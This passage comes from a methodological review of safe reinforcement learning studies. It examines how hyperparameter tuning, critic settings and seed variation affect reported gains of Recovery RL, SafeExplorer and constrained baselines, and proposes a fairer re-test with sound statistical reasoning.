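The imposed threshold affects some methods more than others. LR adds λ(Q − ε) to the loss it minimises, where Q is the critic's score and ε is the threshold. Subtracting a constant doesn't change which action has the lowest loss, so ε matters only because it determines whether λ rises or falls. RSPO lowers λ on a fixed schedule, so ε has no effect on RSPO. SQRL depends on ε more directly because it rejects every action that scores above ε.

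The discount γ affects all four. In Maze it is 0.5, so a collision that is sure to happen scores 0.5 one step ahead but only 0.06 four steps ahead. A switch can work with this critic if one or two steps are enough to turn away. A penalty method learns from differences in score between actions, and these are small far from a wall. A large λ can partly make up for this by magnifying the differences, but it also magnifies the critic's errors.

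RP uses no critic, so this objection doesn't apply to it. But it also didn't get the recorded violations, so no rival had both the recordings and critic settings of its own. Better settings could plausibly close a twofold gap in the ratio, but are much less likely to close a twentyfold one.

### The sensitivity plot

In Thananjeyan and colleagues' sweep of settings on Object Extraction, described earlier, LR, RCPO and RP were relatively sensitive to λ, while Recovery RL kept violations fairly low and still completed the task over a range of thresholds. Results were averaged over ten runs per setting. If this holds generally, a user with little time to tune would do better with Recovery RL.

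The plot covers only this task and the model-based version, and it leaves out SQRL and RSPO. It also keeps γ fixed for Recovery RL, so it doesn't show what happens when the discount and the threshold are both wrong. The two scales are hard to compare because a threshold must lie between 0 and 1, while λ can take any positive value. A wide enough range of λ would make any penalty method look sensitive.

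Rankings by sensitivity can reverse between tasks. *Ordinal Credit Assignment* (2026), which trains agents from comparisons between outcomes, ran each method at nine combinations of learning rate and update epochs and measured how much of its best performance survived at the worst combination:

retention = (AUC_min − R₀) / (AUC_max − R₀)

AUC is the area under the learning curve, and R₀ is a baseline subtracted from both. On LunarLander, the comparison-based method kept 0.89 and PPO kept 0.54. On Acrobot, PPO kept 0.92 and the comparison-based method kept 0.74. An earlier sweep with three seeds had suggested that the comparison-based method was the least sensitive, but a pre-registered test with ten seeds didn't support this. Recovery RL's plot has enough runs per setting to reduce the problem of small samples, but it covers only one task, which is too few to support a general claim.

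### Ordinary settings can change the ranking

The 2020 search covered the settings that control safety, while all methods shared the same learning rate and exploration weight. A sweep in CRAX suggests that general settings like these can matter more than the safety settings.

Tomilin and colleagues varied one setting at a time on three tasks, with three seeds per value. The most striking change came from PPO's clipping parameter, which limits how far one update can move the probability of an action. At 0.3, the update gains nothing from raising that probability by more than 30%, and at 0.1 the limit is 10%. On Point Push, where a robot pushes a block to a goal, lowering the parameter from 0.3 to 0.1 had these effects on final reward:

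| Method | Reward at 0.3 | Reward at 0.1 | Cost at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO-Lagrangian | 25.3 | 81.2 | 24.9 |
| PPO-PID | 31.4 | 81.4 | 25.1 |
| P3O | 34.0 | 82.1 | 25.9 |

FOCOPS, which doesn't use this parameter, earned 50.3 at its standard settings. That was well above the other three methods when they used 0.3, and well below them when they used 0.1. The reversal doesn't depend on leaving FOCOPS untuned, since its best result in a separate sweep of safety settings was 71.2, in runs two-thirds longer. At 0.1, only PPO-Lagrangian stays within the budget of 25, but the other two exceed it by less than one unit.

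Tomilin and colleagues used 0.3 in their main comparison, where FOCOPS had the highest reward of any safe method on this task. That result therefore depends on a setting unrelated to how the methods handle safety.

Giving every method the same value doesn't solve the problem. The entropy coefficient, which rewards a policy for keeping its actions varied, moved the methods in opposite directions on Point Push:

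| Entropy coefficient | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID | P3O | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.7 | 4.0 | 9.8 | 53.5 |
| 0.005 (standard) | 25.3 | 31.4 | 34.0 | 50.3 |
| 0.02 | 70.1 | 69.7 | 74.5 | 29.3 |

A researcher could make either side win by choosing one value for everybody.

Final cost was much steadier than reward. For PPO-Lagrangian, PPO-PID and FOCOPS, it stayed within about 1.5 of the budget in all but one configuration on Point Goal and Point Push. PPOSauté, which adds the remaining safety budget to what the agent observes, was less stable. Its cost on Point Goal was 99.8 with a budget discount of 0.95 and 0.2 with a discount of 0.999. At 0.999 it also earned a slightly negative reward, so the agent stayed safe but made no useful progress on the task.

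The sweep included no recovery methods and recorded only final reward and cost, so it provides no direct evidence about violations during training. But if changing a clipping parameter can triple a Lagrangian baseline's reward at the same cost, then getting twice the reward of an untuned Lagrangian baseline is only weak evidence that a recovery method is better.

Researchers also can't easily guess which setting to tune. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that sensitivity is usually concentrated in a few settings, but which ones they are depends on the algorithm and environment. For ACT, an algorithm that predicts several actions at once, the learning rate mattered most overall, but the number of actions per prediction mattered more on five tasks. Researchers who tune only the usual settings can therefore miss the one that matters most. In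 model-based Recovery RL, the planning horizon is an obvious candidate.

### SafeExplorer's settings

Daneshmand and colleagues set the maximum radius of the safe region by hand, at 2.0 for HalfCheetah, 0.4 for Ant and 0.15 for Go1, in units that aren't comparable between robots. They chose each value so that the recovery policy would stop intervening in normal operation as the region approached full size. They ran no systematic search, although an appendix table lists the radius as a tuned hyperparameter.

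The SafeExplorer paper argues that the choice of radius can't create a false result, because its gradient estimate is unbiased for any radius. That keeps the mathematics sound, but the number of falls still depends heavily on the radius. On Go1, SafeExplorer reduced falls 21-fold compared with PPO at the chosen radius, but only 1.6-fold at a much larger one. Some drop was inevitable, because the recovery policy almost never acts when the radius is very large, and SafeExplorer then behaves like PPO. Even so, the 21-fold figure is a result for only one radius.

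The researchers don't seem to have picked the radius that made their method look best. On Go1, the robot fell 390 times on average when they held the safe region at half its maximum size, compared with 830 when the region grew on a schedule, for nearly the same reward. On HalfCheetah and Ant, no fixed size matched the schedule's combination of high reward and few falls. They ran some experiments at wider maximum radii but didn't systematically vary the maximum radius under the schedule, which would be the most direct test.

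Search effort was uneven. SafeExplorer's imitation weight came from a sweep of five values on HalfCheetah and Ant. The main comparison used default settings for CPO and PPO-Lagrangian and no individual tuning for the two recovery ports. Daneshmand and colleagues then ran a separate sweep for the ports, with three values of one setting each. The table compares the Recovery RL port at its default radius and at the radius with the fewest falls:

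| Robot | Port's default radius: falls, reward | Port's safest radius: falls, reward | SafeExplorer: falls, reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 2,852, 1,500 | 1,557, 3,544 | 15, 3,855 |
| Ant | 51,987, 76 | 15,628, 103 | 866, 2,698 |
| Go1 | 2,132, 2,895 | 1,566, 3,088 | 830, 5,509 |

The default figures for Ant come from the main comparison, and those for the other robots from the sweep. On Ant, the port had more falls than PPO's 37,600 at the default radius. Halving the radius reduced its falls to fewer than half of PPO's, but the robot still didn't learn to walk. So the finding that a recovery policy made Ant less safe than having none holds only for some radii.

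SafeExplorer kept its lead in reward on Go1 after this search. The best reward across 59 runs of the two ports was 5,196, just below the 5,214 of SafeExplorer's worst seed. SafeExplorer also had fewer falls than the Recovery RL port, but this advantage is less certain because the difference was not statistically significant at the two smaller radii (p = 0.16 and 0.15).

CPO and PPO-Lagrangian did not receive such a sweep. Daneshmand and colleagues argue that poor tuning does not explain these methods' many falls on the harder robots, because both met the limit of 0.05 falls per episode on HalfCheetah and exceeded it only on Ant and Go1. They also point out that automatic rescaling favoured both methods.

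Meeting the limit on an easy robot shows that the code works, but the same settings may not suit a harder one. In CRAX, PPO-Lagrangian with the standard clipping parameter earned a reward of 33.9 on Point Goal, close to the 37.2 it earned with the better value. On Point Push, the standard value reduced its reward by more than two-thirds. Another reason for caution is that later groups got better results from CPO in Safety Gym with different exploration noise and code.

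Some of the defaults look worth testing, such as batch size. Daneshmand and colleagues list 2,048 steps of experience per update for the constrained methods and 8,192 for SafeExplorer. An episode lasts up to 1,000 steps, so a constrained method may update on only two full episodes, which is very little evidence for judging whether falls happen in fewer than one episode in twenty. Larger batches may or may not help. PPO-Lagrangian had about 15 times as many falls as SafeExplorer on Go1, so tuning would have to reduce falls greatly to close the gap, but nobody has done the runs needed to support the claim that the gap is "not under-tuning."

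The comparison with plain PPO also needs care. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* says that a safe method is expected to have fewer violations than unconstrained PPO, and recommends stronger baselines such as PPO-Lagrangian, CPO and a rule-based safety controller. PPO with a tuned penalty for each fall, like RP in the 2020 experiment, would be another easy baseline to add, but SafeExplorer's main comparison doesn't include it.

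### A fair test

Trying more settings for one method than for another can make equally good methods look different. Suppose two methods both average five violations per run, with counts that vary as independent accidents would (a Poisson distribution). A research group tries ten equally good settings for the first method, once each, and reports the best run, which has 1.9 violations on average. The group tries only two settings for the second method, and its better run averages 3.8, so the first method looks twice as safe even though the two are equally safe.

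Averaging each setting over ten seeds would reduce this error, since the best of ten averages would be about 3.9. Running the chosen setting again with new seeds would remove it, because both methods would go back to about five. A fair re-test of Recovery RL could work as follows:

1. **Equal search budgets.** Every method gets the same number of trial runs of the same length, for example 40 settings with three seeds each. The search covers the learning rate and the weight on exploration as well as the safety settings. The two versions of Recovery RL count as separate methods, so that Recovery RL doesn't get two chances against each rival's one.
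2. **Separate critic settings.** Each method that uses a critic gets its own discount and threshold, and SQRL gets its own λ. The researchers also repeat the 2020 comparison with shared settings. In a third comparison, they give Recovery RL the critic that LR prefers.
3. **A selection rule fixed in advance.** The researchers choose the setting with the fewest training violations among those that reach a required success rate. The success-to-violation ratio is less suitable for this, because near zero violations a single lucky run can change it greatly.
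4. **Fresh seeds.** The runs used to choose settings don't count in the final comparison.
5. **Results across thresholds.** Each method runs at several levels of caution, and the researchers plot successes against training violations for all of them.

The second step would separate two explanations of the 2020 result. If Recovery RL leads only when every method uses the critic settings that work best for Recovery RL, its lead comes largely from the choice of settings. If it also leads when each method uses the settings that work best for that method, switching policies is probably a better use of the critic than penalising risk.

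The fifth step matters because methods can lose reward at different rates as safety limits tighten. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-Lagrangian with budgets of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the budget from 25 to 15 lowered reward much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. A comparison at a single safety level could test one method just before such a drop and another just after it.

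Some tasks should also be kept out of tuning. *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends developing algorithms on one set of environments and comparing them on another, because the best settings and the resulting rankings vary widely between environments. The researchers chose SafeExplorer's imitation weight without using Go1, and SafeExplorer still had the fewest falls and the highest reward there of all the methods in the main comparison.

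Such a test is feasible in simulation. Searching 40 settings with three seeds each for six methods (the two versions of Recovery RL, SQRL, LR, RCPO and RP) would take 720 runs per task. Testing each method at five levels of caution, with ten new seeds per level, would add 300. SAC, the algorithm underlying all six methods, takes 41 minutes in CRAX to train for 500 million steps on a simple reaching task. At that speed, the 1,020 runs would take about 29 days on one graphics processor, plus the time to run the safety critics and recovery policies and to repeat the search with shared critic settings.

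## Do the gains survive variation between seeds?

A method can also do better in a fairly tuned comparison by luck. The seed determines the random parts of a training run, such as the network's starting weights and the noise in its exploration, so runs that differ only in their seed can turn out very differently. In one batch of ten runs with the Recovery RL port, the Go1 robot fell 523 times with one seed and 6,916 times with another. A reported gain is convincing only if it is large compared with differences like these.

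### Why violation counts vary so much

Fall counts are skewed, with many low values and a few very high ones from failed runs. A count can't go below zero, and a robot that learns to balance early stops falling, but one that never learns keeps falling until the run ends. Daneshmand and colleagues describe their fall totals as heavy-tailed across seeds, meaning that extreme values are much more common than a bell curve would predict.

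They report each average with its standard deviation, which measures how far individual runs typically are from the average:

s = √(Σ(x − mean)² / (n − 1))

Here x is the number of constraint violations in one run and n is the number of runs. The mean and standard deviation also give a lower bound on the violations in the worst run. Since no count is negative, the largest is at least Σx² / Σx, and both sums can be calculated from the published figures.

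With SafeExplorer's imitation weight set to 1, the Ant robot fell an average of 7,738 times per run over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 18,532. One run must therefore have had at least 47,700 of the 77,380 falls, and the other nine averaged at most 3,300.

A failed run can also have a very low count, because a robot that barely moves rarely falls.

### Error bars in the main studies

The standard error estimates how far the average of n runs is likely to be from the average over a very large number of runs:

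standard error = s / √n

Thananjeyan and colleagues plot the mean and standard error for their ten simulated runs, while Daneshmand and colleagues list standard deviations in their tables. With ten runs, the standard error is about a third of the standard deviation, so the same data would appear to vary about a third as much in the first paper as in the second.

Daneshmand and colleagues plot the interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the runs. Suppose eight robots fall 0, 2, 4, 5, 6, 9, 14 and 2,000 times. The interquartile mean is 6 and the ordinary mean is 255. The interquartile mean describes a typical run better, but whoever repairs the robots has to deal with all 2,040 falls. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) discusses the interquartile mean as a proposed way to use fewer runs. For violation counts, it does this partly by discarding the runs with the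 most violations.

The same plots show 95% bootstrap intervals. To compute one from n runs, a program draws n of them at random, allowing repeats, and averages the draw. It repeats this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of those averages form the interval. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it can't account for a kind of failure that never occurred in the sample. If one training run in ten fails badly, there is a 73% chance that three seeds will include no failures, and a 35% chance that ten seeds will include none.

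*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) tested bootstrap intervals by drawing thousands of small samples from 200 real runs. For the median and interquartile mean of scores combined over several tasks, the intervals were good with about ten or more runs but too narrow with three. A single task with high variation can need more runs. In an example from *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, four kinds of 95% interval based on ten runs missed the average of 250 runs. Bootstrap intervals became accurate at about 20 runs, and the average at about 30.

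Other studies report less about variation between seeds. Ray and colleagues include no measure of variation in their main table of Safety Gym results. In CRAX, Tomilin and colleagues give 95% intervals for final reward and cost, but describe their measure of overshoot during training only as an average over ten seeds.

### CRAX's 20-seed study

To study how many seeds a comparison needs, Tomilin and colleagues also trained eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on the easiest level of all eight tasks. For each number of seeds, they took half the width of the 95% interval around the average final score and divided it by that average. Averaged over algorithms, tasks, and both reward and cost, this ratio was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. Each seed after the fifth reduced it much less.

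Part of the steep early drop probably comes from the interval formula. A few runs give a poor estimate of the spread, so the usual 95% interval extends 12.7 standard errors to each side with two runs, 4.3 with three and 2.8 with five.

On two tasks, Reacher Reach and Point Push, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20, because the first three runs happened to agree and later runs did not. A reader who saw only three seeds would have had no sign that the interval was too narrow.

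The number of seeds needed also depends on the task. With ten seeds, the half-width was about 5% on Point Goal and Point Circle but about 30% on Point Push, Spider Lift and Walker Pathway. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% with 20 seeds because some runs never learned a useful policy.

These percentages describe the final policy's reward and cost, not violations during training. Violation counts can be much less certain. The table applies the usual formula for a 95% interval to SafeExplorer's ten runs on each robot, and gives the half-width as a share of the mean:

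| Robot | Final reward | Training falls |
|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 18% | 69% |
| Ant | 6% | 59% |
| Go1 | 2% | 19% |

With ten runs on Ant, SafeExplorer's reward is uncertain by up to 6%, but its fall count is uncertain by more than half. Ten seeds may therefore be enough to compare rewards but too few to compare falls.

### PPO and the Recovery RL port on HalfCheetah

On HalfCheetah, PPO averaged 3,899 falls with a standard deviation of 1,573, and the Recovery RL port averaged 1,298 with a standard deviation of 2,492. Dividing the gap by its standard error shows how large it is relative to the variation between seeds:

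(3,899 − 1,298) / √(1,573²/10 + 2,492²/10) = 2,601 / 932 ≈ 2.8

With ten seeds, the port's advantage meets a common requirement that the gap be at least two standard errors. With three seeds per method and the same spread, the standard error would be 1,701 and the gap would be only about 1.5 standard errors. The advantage would then fall short of the requirement, which rises to about three standard errors when each method has only three seeds.

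Even the ten-seed calculation is rough, because the formula works best when averages vary symmetrically. Applied to the port alone, it gives a 95% interval from −485 to 3,081 falls, which includes impossible negative counts. The port's average also depends heavily on one run, which must have had at least 5,600 of the 12,980 falls, so at least one robot with a recovery policy fell more often than the average robot without one.

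In the tuning sweep, the port averaged 2,852 falls over ten more seeds at the same radius, more than twice as many as before, with a standard deviation of 4,883. Against the original PPO runs, the gap shrinks to 0.6 standard errors. But PPO's count also varied. In a separate batch of ten runs of the same length, PPO averaged 5,505 falls. The reported benefit of the port therefore depends on which batches are compared:

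| | Port, first batch (1,298) | Port, second batch (2,852) |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, first batch (3,899) | 3.0 times fewer falls | 1.4 times fewer |
| PPO, second batch (5,505) | 4.2 times fewer | 1.9 times fewer |

Pooling the batches gives 20 seeds per method, with averages of 4,702 falls for PPO and 2,075 for the port, a gap of about 2.7 standard errors. The port probably reduces falls on HalfCheetah by a factor of around two, but the threefold reduction in the main comparison was partly luck. If the pooled figures are right, a new experiment would need about 22 seeds per method for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

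The gain is much clearer on Go1, where the port's reduction in falls compared with PPO is more than 23 standard errors with ten seeds and would be about 13 with three. On Ant, the port fell more often than PPO, by 3.4 standard errors, so the evidence of harm there is at least as strong as the evidence of benefit on HalfCheetah.

### When a new batch changes the result

SafeExplorer's lead over PPO is too large for seed variation to explain, but its size is uncertain. Daneshmand and colleagues give 95% bootstrap intervals for the reduction in falls: 148 to 491 times on HalfCheetah, 27 to 79 on Ant and 18 to 25 on Go1. The HalfCheetah interval may be too narrow. Another ten runs with the same SafeExplorer settings averaged 33 falls instead of 15.3. That would be a 118-fold reduction from the original PPO runs, which is below the interval.

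Daneshmand and colleagues also warn that one of their findings depends on the seeds. On HalfCheetah, SafeExplorer without the imitation term earned an average reward of 3,870 in a batch of five seeds, but only 2,608 in a batch of ten. Its average number of falls rose from 73 to 243, and the standard deviation rose from 19 to 384. The five runs were too similar to show how much the number of falls could vary between seeds. In the batch of ten, at least one run had 789 or more falls.

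The change affects conclusions about which parts of the method work. Replacing the learned value estimate during recoveries with an exact one seems to add 1,888 to the reward with the five-seed figure, but only 626 with the ten-seed figure. Full SafeExplorer earned 3,855, so the imitation term seems to add no reward with the five-seed figure, but about 1,250 with the ten-seed figure. Only the conclusion that imitation reduces falls on this robot holds with both.

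### What zero violations can show

A run without violations doesn't prove that the risk is zero. Suppose episodes are independent and each has probability p of a violation. The chance of seeing none in 300 episodes is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is 0.00994. So after 300 clean episodes, the violation rate could still be nearly 1% at the 95% confidence level. At that rate, a robot that did its job 1,000 times a week would average about ten violations a week. For other run lengths, the 95% upper limit on the violation rate is approximately 3 divided by the number of clean episodes.

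This calculation suits tests of a fixed policy in randomly chosen situations. For example, Zhang and colleagues tested the trained Recovery RL agent on their DynamicEnv task and found no violations in 500 random episodes, which puts the upper limit on that policy's violation rate at about 0.6%.

Episodes during learning have no single violation rate, because the policy changes with each update. They are also not independent. Neighbouring episodes use almost the same policy, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and all the episodes in a run share a seed. Suppose the 300 clean episodes come from ten runs of 30 episodes, and every run is either safe throughout or unsafe throughout. The sample then contains only ten independent results, and up to 26% of new runs could be unsafe.

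Recovery RL had almost no violations in Navigation 2. Even if none of the ten runs had a violation, the same upper limit of 26% would apply to the share of new training runs with one. Thousands of violation-free episodes within those ten runs wouldn't lower that limit, because they would all come from the same ten seeds.

Rounding can also produce a zero. With recovery off, SafeExplorer averaged 0.00 falls per episode on HalfCheetah over about 2,400 test episodes, but up to 11 falls would still round to 0.00.

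### Three runs on a surgical robot

For the surgical robot, Thananjeyan and colleagues plotted all three runs of each method, which is more informative than an average with an error bar. A 95% bootstrap interval for the median of three runs is the range from the lowest to the highest. All three runs will fall on the same side of the true median a quarter of the time by chance, so this interval would contain the true median only 75% of the time.

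Comparing ranks avoids the problem of skew because it doesn't matter how extreme the worst run is. But three runs per method limit how strong the evidence can be. If two methods were equally safe, there would still be a 1 in 20 chance that all three runs of the first had fewer violations than all three runs of the second. With ten runs per method, the chance of complete separation in that direction would be less than 1 in 180,000. Daneshmand and colleagues make a similar calculation for HalfCheetah, where SafeExplorer's three successful runs each had fewer falls before success than any of the five successful runs of the legged-robot port. The probability of that happening by chance is 1 in 56.

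Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with two other methods on the surgical robot, with three runs of each, so the evidence there is somewhat stronger than a single comparison of three runs with three. If Recovery RL's three runs were the safest of all nine, the probability of that happening by chance would be 1 in 84. However, the paper says only that Recovery RL was "generally" safer and more successful, which doesn't establish that each of its runs was safer than every run of the other methods.

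Recovery RL also did better in the earlier experiment with the invisible stay-out zone, so its advantage on this robot is more likely to be real. The size of that advantage is much less certain, because each method had only three runs, and a single bad run could considerably change either the twelvefold or the threefold figure.

The diagnosis of what caused the collisions has the same weakness. Thananjeyan and colleagues report the share of physical violations that happened while the recovery policy was active as 0.000 ± 0.000. The second number, the standard error, is zero only because all three runs gave the same result. With only three clean runs, the recovery policy could still fail to prevent a collision in up to 63% of training runs (95% upper confidence limit).
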